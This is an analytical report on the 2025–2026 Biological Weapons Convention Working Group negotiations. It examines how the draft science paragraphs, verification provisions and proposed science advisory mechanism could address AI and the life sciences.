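**Vigilance and sharing of views.** Under paragraph 10, states would monitor emerging and converging technologies for ways to implement the Convention better, as well as for risks. They would also describe their national approaches in working papers and presentations. For example, one government might explain how it tests biological design tools before their release, and another how it uses AI to detect outbreaks. Meetings are supposed to include "the full range of perspectives from all regions", which would give developing countries a chance to raise access to AI. The paragraph also covers practical measures for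 the "national governance of biological security". Annex I does not define this phrase, but it could include rules for AI developers.

Paragraph 11 overlaps with paragraph 10 and mostly describes what states already do, as the word "continue" indicates. Its main addition is a reference to compliance and verification. A state that thought AI would make cheating easier to detect or hide could submit a paper explaining why. But there is no deadline, and a state could submit nothing for five years without departing from either paragraph. Nobody would have to read the papers or respond to them.

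Paragraph 12 concerns horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Of the five science paragraphs listed here, only this one and paragraph 13, on national measures, treat technology purely as a source of possible weapons. A scan in 2025 might have warned delegates how soon people would be using AI to design new viruses. The stated aim of paragraph 12 is "early warning", but the paragraph does not specify whom a state should warn, and it leaves each government to rely on whatever experts it has.

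**National measures.** Under paragraph 13, states should take account of their national circumstances and of relevant international instruments while they develop measures against misuse. The word "should" makes the paragraph look stronger, but it applies only to taking account of these things, and the wording presupposes that states are developing the measures. Article IV of the Convention already obliges every state party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory. A government that knowingly let a company use AI to design a weapon would have to answer for it under Article IV, and paragraph 13 would add very little.

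Paragraph 33, in the section on national implementation, might be more useful. It would encourage states to update their laws and policies on overseeing "dual-use" materials, technologies and science, meaning those with both peaceful and hostile uses. The pre-release safety tests that the INHR/CNAS group proposed would fit there. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates agreed a "significantly streamlined" paragraph on national implementation in February 2026. Meyer did not read it out, so the transcript does not show whether it still includes "technologies".

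**Expert panels.** Paragraph 14 is the only science paragraph that names a body to carry out a task. Under it, the support unit would help states obtain views from scientists in different regions and disciplines, possibly through panels at meetings. These could include computer scientists, whom the organisers of the Trieste exercise had struggled to recruit. The unit already holds briefings on AI with UNIDIR, so the paragraph would endorse and perhaps expand existing work. The unit would have to do this work "within existing mandates and available resources". A separate paragraph of the October draft would raise the unit's staff from four to seven, but in February delegates left the numbers in square brackets until they knew what the whole package would require.

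Paragraph 24(c) of the October draft could matter most for AI. The draft would create an open-ended working group on compliance and verification, and 24(c) would have the group consider scientific developments that might affect proposed verification measures or make new ones possible. AI could do either, since it might help someone design an agent that inspectors' tests would miss, and it might also help analysts find gaps in a state's declarations. A delegation could use 24(c) to raise the US idea.

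Any AI tool would then have to meet the conditions in paragraph 23, under which verification methods should provide "credible evidence" in a timely and efficient way, without prejudice to national security or intellectual property. It would be hard to meet the condition of credible evidence with a model trained on secret intelligence. The timetable is another drawback, because the new group would not report until the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless states called a special conference earlier.

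Trials under paragraph 26 could start sooner. States would test verification measures in practice, in close cooperation with industry, and send their findings to the new group. For example, two governments could run the same software on their own declarations and research records, then visit the laboratories it flagged to see how many flags were false alarms. This would give delegates real error rates to discuss. Such a modest project would not need agreement on a worldwide AI system, but paragraph 26 includes no funding for it.

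### Which passages survived

Delegates shortened the first half of Annex I over the winter. In October the section on transparency began at paragraph 15. By February two of its paragraphs were numbered 12 and 13, according to CBW Events, so at least three earlier paragraphs had been cut or merged. The two paragraphs on codes of conduct became one. Delegates may also have merged paragraphs 10 and 11, which seem suited to it, but this is a guess.

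Whatever remains of the October paragraphs on vigilance, foresight, national measures and expert panels was probably already green in the draft of 6 August 2026. The United Nations transcript shows that when Meyer went through the yellow text in Annex I on 17 August, he moved directly from paragraph 6, on cooperation, to paragraph 14, on transparency. Each of the science paragraphs between them was therefore either green or still open, and the only one he then took up from the open text was paragraph 11, on codes of conduct. A small group worked on science later in the week, but Guthrie's account of its results covers only the science mechanism.

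The verification passages are easier to trace. Paragraph 23 of the October draft, on methods, had become paragraph 17 by February. If the order stayed the same, paragraph 24(c) became part of paragraph 18. On 21 August the small group on verification presented new text for the unresolved sub-paragraphs on what the future talks would cover, and CBW Events reported that almost all the sub-paragraphs were now green. So states have probably agreed to some reference to scientific developments, although the wording may have changed.

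By the same count, the paragraph on trials became number 20. Delegates turned paragraph 20 green on 17 August without discussion. Meyer did not read it aloud, so the numbering is the only evidence that it was the paragraph on trials.

Green text on verification would be of little use if states could not agree on the group meant to apply it. In August, states still disputed paragraph 16, which sets the group's task. Russia wanted the aim to be a legally binding verification mechanism and said it saw no other valid kind. The United States replied that it could not accept that wording. Guthrie had found a clear consensus in February that the group should exist, so the disagreement was about its purpose.

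### Whether any state asked to name AI or leave it out

No state is on record as asking for Annex I to name AI, or to leave out AI in particular. The closest request was the call in August 2025 for technology-agnostic wording, which would have kept Annex I from naming AI or any other technology. Guthrie did not identify the delegations that made the call or report that they had AI in mind.

Meyer evidently thought the draft was relevant to AI. In his opening remarks on 17 August 2026, he spoke of the "convergence of AI and biology", which resembles the draft's phrase about converging technologies. He warned of a gap between what the technology could do and states' ability to govern it, and said the group's work mattered because it could close that gap. No delegation took up the point that morning. Delegations spent the next three hours discussing the colours of paragraphs, the funding of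 cooperation, codes of conduct and declarations. At lunchtime, in another room, UNODA and AI Safety Asia ran a simulation of AI-enabled biological threats for diplomats.

A government may have raised AI in private. Much of the drafting took place in closed small groups and in informal consultations, including six rounds between 13 March and 5 August 2026. The public record might not show a proposal on AI that failed in those discussions.

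Adding AI became harder as more of the text turned green. On 11 February, Meyer told delegates that 70 per cent of the draft was green, and by 18 August the figure was 90.6 per cent. He repeatedly refused to reopen green passages, though he allowed exceptions when nobody objected. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* records Meyer refusing to let Russia add details about meetings to a green paragraph. China suggested a new paragraph as one option, and the delegations agreed on one, which Russia then dictated. A state that wanted to name AI in December could try the same approach, but one objection would stop it.

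### The case for and against naming AI (analysis)

Meyer gave no public reason for using general terms in the October draft. The arguments below are analysis. Only one of them, the concern about dated wording, is a position that delegations are known to have taken on AI.

General wording about emerging and converging technologies would still apply at the 2032 conference, by which time a paragraph about chatbots or protein design tools might look narrow. States might also read a list of named technologies as complete and pay less attention to anything missing from it.

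General wording is also easier to agree on. The paragraph on codes of conduct shows how naming something specific can cause disagreement. In the October 2025 draft, states would have "welcomed" the Tianjin guidelines as one of several useful models. By August 2026 the text had them "acknowledge the development of" the guidelines, but the United States still wanted to delete the sentence. Russia wanted to keep that sentence and delete the more general one before it. China said "acknowledge" was its limit, Iran preferred "take note", and India wanted to make clear that the guidelines came from outside the Convention.

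Naming AI as a danger in the draft could cause similar trouble. Importing countries might ask for a matching sentence on access, and exporting countries might then want one on controls. The United States might also examine any such reference closely, despite its own AI initiative, because it objects to global governance of AI.

The main argument against general wording is that it creates no duty to consider AI. A state could report on gene editing every year, never mention AI, and still comply with all the science paragraphs. General wording is also a problem for countries that want AI for public health. A government asking for models or training could cite Article X, but no sentence in Annex I would recognise AI as something states should share.

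The durability argument is also weaker for Annex I than for the treaty itself, because delegates could replace an outdated reference to AI at the next Review Conference.

Naming one technology also doesn't have to exclude others. In February 2026 delegates disagreed about whether to list the kinds of help that states could offer each other, such as mobile laboratories. Some wanted to move the details to a footnote, while others feared a "Pandora's box" of further footnotes. The facilitator, Husham Ahmed of Pakistan, kept the list and added that the examples were "illustrative". Meyer treated the resulting package of four paragraphs as accepted, pending a reply from Paris, though Russia kept an alternative to one sentence in brackets. The phrase "such as artificial intelligence" would likewise present AI as one example among other technologies.

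General wording seems a reasonable choice for most of the science paragraphs, because naming AI in them would achieve little. If paragraph 10 said "such as artificial intelligence", states would still not have to act on it. Adding the same phrase to 24(c), however, would guarantee AI a place on the agenda of a group that might meet for 20 days a year under the October draft.

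## AI and the draft science mechanism in 2026

The verification group would look at AI only where it affected the checking of compliance. The proposed science mechanism would have a wider remit and meet every year, so it is the likeliest route for AI into the Convention's regular work. Its rules are in Annex III of the Chair's draft report. In the October 2025 version, that annex does not name AI either, but the mechanism would advise states on:

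- developments that could pose a significant risk
- developments that could help to strengthen the Convention
- ways of governing science that promote benefits and reduce risks
- sharing new information so that countries can build up their own capacity

An AI topic could fit under any of these, though the last comes closest to the access argument. The mechanism would have no authority over policy, so states could ignore its advice.

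### The three bodies

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 combines a large open body with a small expert one. Most delegations had wanted this combination since 2023, and scientists had tested it in Trieste with AI as the topic.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that nominates one | 4 days a year | A broad annual review of the assigned topics |
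| Reporting Committee | 25 experts whom the Review Conference appoints | Two meetings a year, 3 days each | An annual report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts each, including outsiders | As needed | A report on one narrow issue |

The Review Group is meant to include all 189 states parties, which could make it unwieldy. If each sent an expert who spoke for ten minutes, the statements would take 31.5 hours, while four days of six-hour meetings provide 24. Most of the detailed work on AI would therefore fall to the committee or a temporary working group.

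Governments would nominate the experts, who would serve as individuals. Under the draft, committee members should come from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies", and defence and military organisations. A firm that sells protein design software might count as a biological company, but a developer of general-purpose chatbots probably would not, although such developers employ many of the people who know these models best. A temporary working group could include these employees, but its members would still have to be citizens of states parties. This excludes specialists from Israel, for example, because it has not joined the Convention.

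All three bodies would meet in private, so experts could discuss details of AI misuse that nobody should publish. But under the draft, the support unit "may" post findings online but is not required to, so a report on AI might never reach the public.

### An AI topic under the October 2025 rules

In this hypothetical example, states choose "AI and the life sciences" as a theme, and the specific topic is whether protein design tools could produce new toxins. States have not set dates for the 2027 Review Conference, so the example assumes that it ends on 10 December 2027. The later dates follow from the October rules, except those of the committee's meetings, which are guesses.

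| Step | Rule in the October draft | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The Review Conference chooses broad themes by consensus | 10 December 2027 |
| Assignment | The conference, or a later Meeting of States Parties, assigns specific topics | 10 December 2027 |
| Nominations | States have 60 days to name experts to the Review Group | By 8 February 2028 |
| Review | The Review Group normally meets within 90 days of the conference | By 9 March 2028 |
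| Report | The Reporting Committee meets twice during the year | June and September 2028 |
| Delivery | The next Meeting of States Parties receives the review and the report | December 2028 |

States would receive their report after about a year, which would include ten days of meetings. Any other topics assigned that year would have to share those ten days.

The first round would probably run late, because under the October draft the mechanism's chair should also have the list of nominees ready for states 45 days before the Review Group meets. If states took the full 60 days to nominate, the group could not meet until 24 March 2028, which is 105 days after the invitation and 15 days past the normal limit. Delegates may have fixed this in August 2026, when they agreed that the group would begin its work once the 60 days were over.

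The Review Group would describe what the tools can do and where experts disagree, and the committee would turn that into recommendations. If the committee wanted a closer study, it could recommend a temporary working group of toxin chemists and AI specialists. The mechanism's chair would then put the proposal to states under a silence procedure, meaning it goes ahead unless a state objects in writing. The October draft requires this procedure twice, once to create the group and once to approve its members, so one government could stop the group at either point. A lack of money could also stop it.

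AI may also change between conferences. If a new kind of design tool appeared in January 2029, the Meeting of States Parties that December could assign it as a topic, and the report would follow in December 2030, 23 months after the tool appeared. The process could be faster, since any member could add an item within the mandate to their own body's agenda. But if states decided the tool fell outside the chosen themes, it might have to wait for the 2032 conference and a report in 2033. A broad theme would therefore be more useful for AI than a narrow one.

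The results could also reach the proposed mechanism on cooperation. Its steering group of 20 states would coordinate with the science mechanism to find discoveries that open "new avenues of cooperation". If the experts concluded that AI could spot outbreaks early, for instance, a country could apply to the cooperation fund for training in using it. That would meet part of the demand for access, provided that donors contributed to the voluntary fund.

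### Changes in February and August 2026

At the close of the seventh session in December 2025, about half of the whole draft was green, according to CBW Events. Delegates worked through most of the science annex in the next two sessions. The main changes that could affect an AI topic were:

| Feature | October 2025 | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reporting | The committee reports to the Meeting of States Parties | The Review Group reports to states parties |
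| Material for the Review Conference | A broad study and a report on the assigned topics | A five-year compilation |
| Duration of temporary working groups | "For a limited time" | "For a specific time" |
| Notice before a temporary group meets | 30 days | 60 days, or less if its members agree |
| Size of the committee | "Up to 25" in one passage and 25 in another | Up to 25 |

The rule on notice came out of the February session. CBW Events reports that delegates recognised that a group might have to deal with something urgent. They had considered a provision for "emergency meetings", but that would have required them to define an emergency. Letting the members shorten the notice avoids that problem and would suit a group asked to assess a newly released AI model.

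In February delegates also agreed to pay the committee's experts from the contributions that all states parties must make. This would make it easier for AI specialists from poorer countries to take part. Temporary working groups could draw on both compulsory and voluntary contributions, but it was unclear who would settle the budget of a group created by silence procedure.

Under a plan that gained support in February, the mechanism's chair would draw up a list of committee members for the Review Conference to adopt as a package. But there can be no chair until the conference creates the mechanism. Guthrie thought there was a strong case for a one-off arrangement. Without one, the first AI topic could wait for months while states worked out who was allowed to appoint whom.

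Guthrie also noticed how few delegates understood scientific advice. Before the 2022 conference, several people and organisations had worked hard to explain to diplomats how scientific advisory bodies work. By February 2026, after routine changes of posting, perhaps only a handful of the diplomats in the room had heard those explanations. He thought tight rules on reporting could produce worse advice, because experts often know of complications that the people asking the question do not. For example, a committee asked only whether chatbots are dangerous might need to explain that specialised design tools are the more pressing issue.

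### The dispute over annual reports

The most important dispute for AI, on the afternoon of 18 August, was about who would consider the Reporting Committee's annual report and when. The draft already required the committee to prepare the report. Meyer suggested accepting the words "for consideration by the Review Conference" by removing the square brackets around them, but several delegations thought he meant deleting the words. Under that wording, five annual reports could have accumulated before anyone formally considered them.

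According to the machine-generated United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom objected that this would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama pointed out that nobody proposed to wait five years before approving cooperation projects. Singapore also wanted annual reporting, and the United States proposed sending the reports to the Meeting of States Parties each year. South Korea, France and Germany supported the American amendment.

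Russia replied that Article XII gives the review of science to the Review Conference. This argument is weak, because Article XII requires Review Conferences to take account of new science but does not forbid states to discuss it between conferences. Cuba opposed sending the reports to the annual meeting. Iran wanted the committee to submit its work to the Review Group, which would then advise the Review Conference. Meyer eventually moved the paragraph back and complained that the meeting had lost half an hour for nothing.

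Nobody in the transcript mentioned AI, though its rapid progress is probably the best argument for having states consider reports annually. The US National Academies' judgement that AI tools could not design new viruses was out of date within 18 months. If a committee finished a report in 2028 and states took it up only in 2032, the report would be out of date by then.

A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. According to CBW Events, the Review Group would report every year to "states parties", and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Delegates marked the three paragraphs green. The wording leaves open whether the annual meeting would discuss the reports, so governments could receive a warning about AI every year and still have no agreed occasion to discuss it together.

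It may also slow the reports down. In the example above, the Reporting Committee would finish in September 2028. If its findings had to go through the Review Group, they might have to wait until that group's next meeting in early 2029. Germany had raised a similar problem about Iran's proposal on 18 August. States could avoid the delay by changing the order of the meetings.

On 18 August the draft said the mechanism would report to states "upon their request", a phrase absent from the October version. Read strictly, it would stop experts from warning states about an AI development that no state had asked about. The small group reworked this passage, but Guthrie does not record whether the phrase survived.

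On 20 August delegates also agreed that temporary working groups "may be established for a specific time". The change from October is slight, because a group on AI would still have to finish by a set date. States would then need to create another group or leave the subject to the committee.

### Experts with ties to AI companies

Delegates spent much of the same afternoon on conflicts of interest. The draft would have each member of the Reporting Committee and of any temporary working group submit a statement of conflicts to the support unit. Conflicts would soon arise with AI, because someone who understands a commercial design tool well may work for its developer, own shares in the company or receive research money from it.

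Meyer asked what would happen if an expert lied, and whether states should blame the scientist or the government that nominated them. Canada, whose delegate had a scientific background, said that such statements are routine in science and are not meant as punishment. The United States added that experts with ties to industry might be the most useful, as long as everyone knew about the ties.

Russia saw no need for the paragraph and feared that unfounded accusations could be used to block experts' work. India suggested making the statements voluntary, but Panama said that would undermine the mechanism. France wanted experts to submit them before their appointment, while Peru wanted the duty to last throughout their term. Peru's version would suit AI best, because a researcher could join the committee from a university and move to an AI company a year later. Delegates had not agreed by the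 end of the day.

The October draft was stricter than the text delegates were debating. It required members to disclose conflicts of interest immediately and allowed the chair to ask them to withdraw from the work concerned. Germany recalled that delegates had deleted earlier language on consequences during the negotiations.

### Consensus and the annual meeting

At the start of the August session, Meyer set aside disputes over the role of consensus in the new bodies and over the powers of the Meeting of States Parties because delegations were too far apart. Both disputes would affect who could keep AI off the agenda.

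Under the October draft, states would need consensus to choose a theme, and the experts would need it to adopt each review or report. In February some delegations wanted to delete "by consensus" from the paragraph on themes, arguing that the Working Group should not tell the Review Conference how to decide. The conference's rules allow a vote as a last resort. Keeping the phrase would arguably remove that option for themes, so a single government could block AI as a theme.

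Consensus among experts is a different matter, since scientists can disagree about evidence without having a political dispute. The October draft allows for this by including minority views in the reports. In February, many of the delegations that wanted consensus reports accepted that a report could set out all the experts' differing views. Including those views would protect an expert who thought the committee had exaggerated the danger of chatbots. It would help the majority less if that expert refused to adopt the report until the others softened it.

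On the last afternoon in August, delegates agreed two paragraphs on the Reporting Committee but left the words "by consensus" out of the agreed part. They disagreed over another paragraph. According to a second United Nations transcript, Russia asked for brackets around all of it because both its sentences were linked to consensus. Germany asked for brackets around only "by consensus", and Russia then preferred to return to the Chair's original version.

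The October draft would let the Meeting of States Parties, which is held every year, assign topics within a theme and manage the mechanism's budget and organisation. Some delegations want to keep such powers with the Review Conference. In February others asked what would happen if that conference failed to agree on, for example, the committee's membership, since the mechanism might then be inactive for five years. One precedent for leaving such decisions to the annual meeting is from 2017, when it adopted a work programme for 2018 to 2020 after the 2016 Review Conference had failed to agree on one.

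That precedent is less reassuring than it looks because the annual meeting also works by consensus. In December 2025 it sat for only one day because Russia blocked its agenda. Empowering the meeting to assign AI topics would create more opportunities to assign them, but each would depend on the meeting taking place properly.

By 18 August, the draft offered another way for states to add an AI topic between conferences. The Review Group would discuss topics from the Review Conference and "any additional topic approved by State Parties". Russia did not agree to mark that sentence green. On 21 August delegates agreed new text on the Review Group's topics, but Guthrie does not give the wording, so it is unclear whether states could still add an AI topic this way.

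The two sides also disagree about who the experts should be. Most delegations that spoke wanted the draft to call for fair geographical representation and gender balance, and on 18 August the United States was the only one that would not join them. Uganda argued that experts should not discuss outbreaks without people from the countries where they occur. The same argument applies to AI, because a committee drawn mainly from countries with large AI companies could easily overlook how useful a free model is to a laboratory elsewhere.

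### Cassidy Nelson's proposal for the first theme

Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, has proposed making AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first theme. No state is on record as backing the idea. Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions mention no discussion of what the first theme should be, and delegates were still arguing about how to choose one.

The draft leaves the choice of themes to the Review Conference, so a government could put her proposal forward in 2027 even if the Working Group's report does not include it. The draft also uses the plural "themes", so states could choose AI together with another topic, such as disease surveillance. That might make AI easier to accept for countries that see talk of AI risk as a step towards export controls.

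AI is a broad enough theme to give the experts several years of work. They could begin with protein design and toxins, then turn to viruses, chatbots, the screening of DNA orders or the use of AI in verification. They could also update earlier findings as the models improved, which would not be possible with a single report. However, some delegations in 2023 wanted a general review of science first, and some of the Trieste experts feared that AI would distract governments from older threats. AI would also be a difficult first subject for a body with new members and untried rules, since states already disagree about who should have access to the technology.

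On balance, the proposal is sound. The mechanism will need a subject that matters to most of its members, and AI affects both the security and the cooperation sides of the Convention. The theme would need careful wording, because "risks from AI" would probably draw objections before the experts met. "AI and the life sciences" would leave room to discuss benefits and access.

### The chemical weapons body's group on AI

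The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, already has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 members. The board's temporary working group on AI published its report in March 2026, when delegates in Geneva had not yet agreed how to set up their own temporary working groups.

The main difference is that, under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation's Director-General appoints the board and may set up temporary working groups after consulting it.

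| Decision | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons, October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the standing experts | The Director-General | The Review Conference |
| Who creates a temporary group | The Director-General, after consulting the board | States parties, if none objects |
| Who receives the advice | The Director-General, who advises states | States parties |

A Director-General who thinks AI deserves study can therefore start the work without asking every government. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such official, and its support unit is tiny by comparison. Some states may prefer this, because a Director-General could choose topics they dislike. But it means that a biological group on AI could go ahead only if none of 189 governments objected.

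In August, India mentioned experiences under the Chemical Weapons Convention that may have raised concerns about the politicisation of conflicts of interest. But Poland's delegate, who had earlier experience with the chemical board, knew of no case in which a state had abused the rules to challenge a member's impartiality.

The chemical group's work could also save the biological experts in Geneva some time. Both treaties cover toxins such as ricin and saxitoxin, so findings on how AI might help someone design or make a toxin would be relevant to both groups. The chemical treaty does not cover viruses and bacteria, so only the Biological Weapons Convention deals with the questions that AI-enabled biodesign raises about them.

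### Meyer's August remarks and Guterres's December message

The clearest official statements on AI in 2026 came from the people running or opening the meetings. Meyer opened the August session by citing reports of AI-designed viruses, though Guthrie does not identify the research Meyer had in mind. In the best-known work of this kind, published in September 2025, scientists in California used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Some of the designs worked when the team built them in the laboratory.

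The scientists started from a small, well-studied virus and had to make and test many designs to find the ones that worked. Their result shows that AI had passed a limit that leading experts still took for granted a few months earlier, which was Meyer's reason for telling delegates to hurry. It does not show that AI can design a virus that would spread among people.

His appeal had little effect that day. Delegations objected to paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and a packed small-group meeting achieved little. Meyer ended the day early, telling delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted "to be serious".

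Guterres spoke by video when the tenth session opened on 7 December. He mentioned promising breakthroughs, but most of his message was about risk. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he warned that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", much as Meyer had in August. He also asked states to give the new mechanisms "the people and resources they need". Blick's *L’IA facilite le développement des armes biologiques, avertit l’ONU* (2026) reports that he called the moment crucial and said that AI and other advances were testing the Convention as never before. Neither account mentions him proposing an AI theme or specific wording on AI.

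His request for staff points to a gap in the October draft. Annex III would add three full-time posts to support the science mechanism. Annex I would also add three posts, but for both mechanisms and several other new tasks. If these are the same three posts, the science mechanism would get only part of the staff's time, and they would have to organise meetings on AI alongside their other work.

The tenth session was due to run until 11 December in the Tempus Building in Geneva, according to UNODA. The venue may make small-group work harder. Guthrie found that small groups had worked better in August than in earlier sessions at the Tempus Building, because the main hall used in August had meeting rooms one floor below. As of 7 December, no outcome had appeared, and it was not known whether delegates would adopt the report.

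If they do, the Review Conference can establish the mechanism in 2027 and choose its first themes. Otherwise, the design may not survive. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Guthrie reports that individual delegates had begun to wonder about using a different forum, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks could fit there, and that advice might cover AI. But the protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so it would offer little to countries that want AI for public health.
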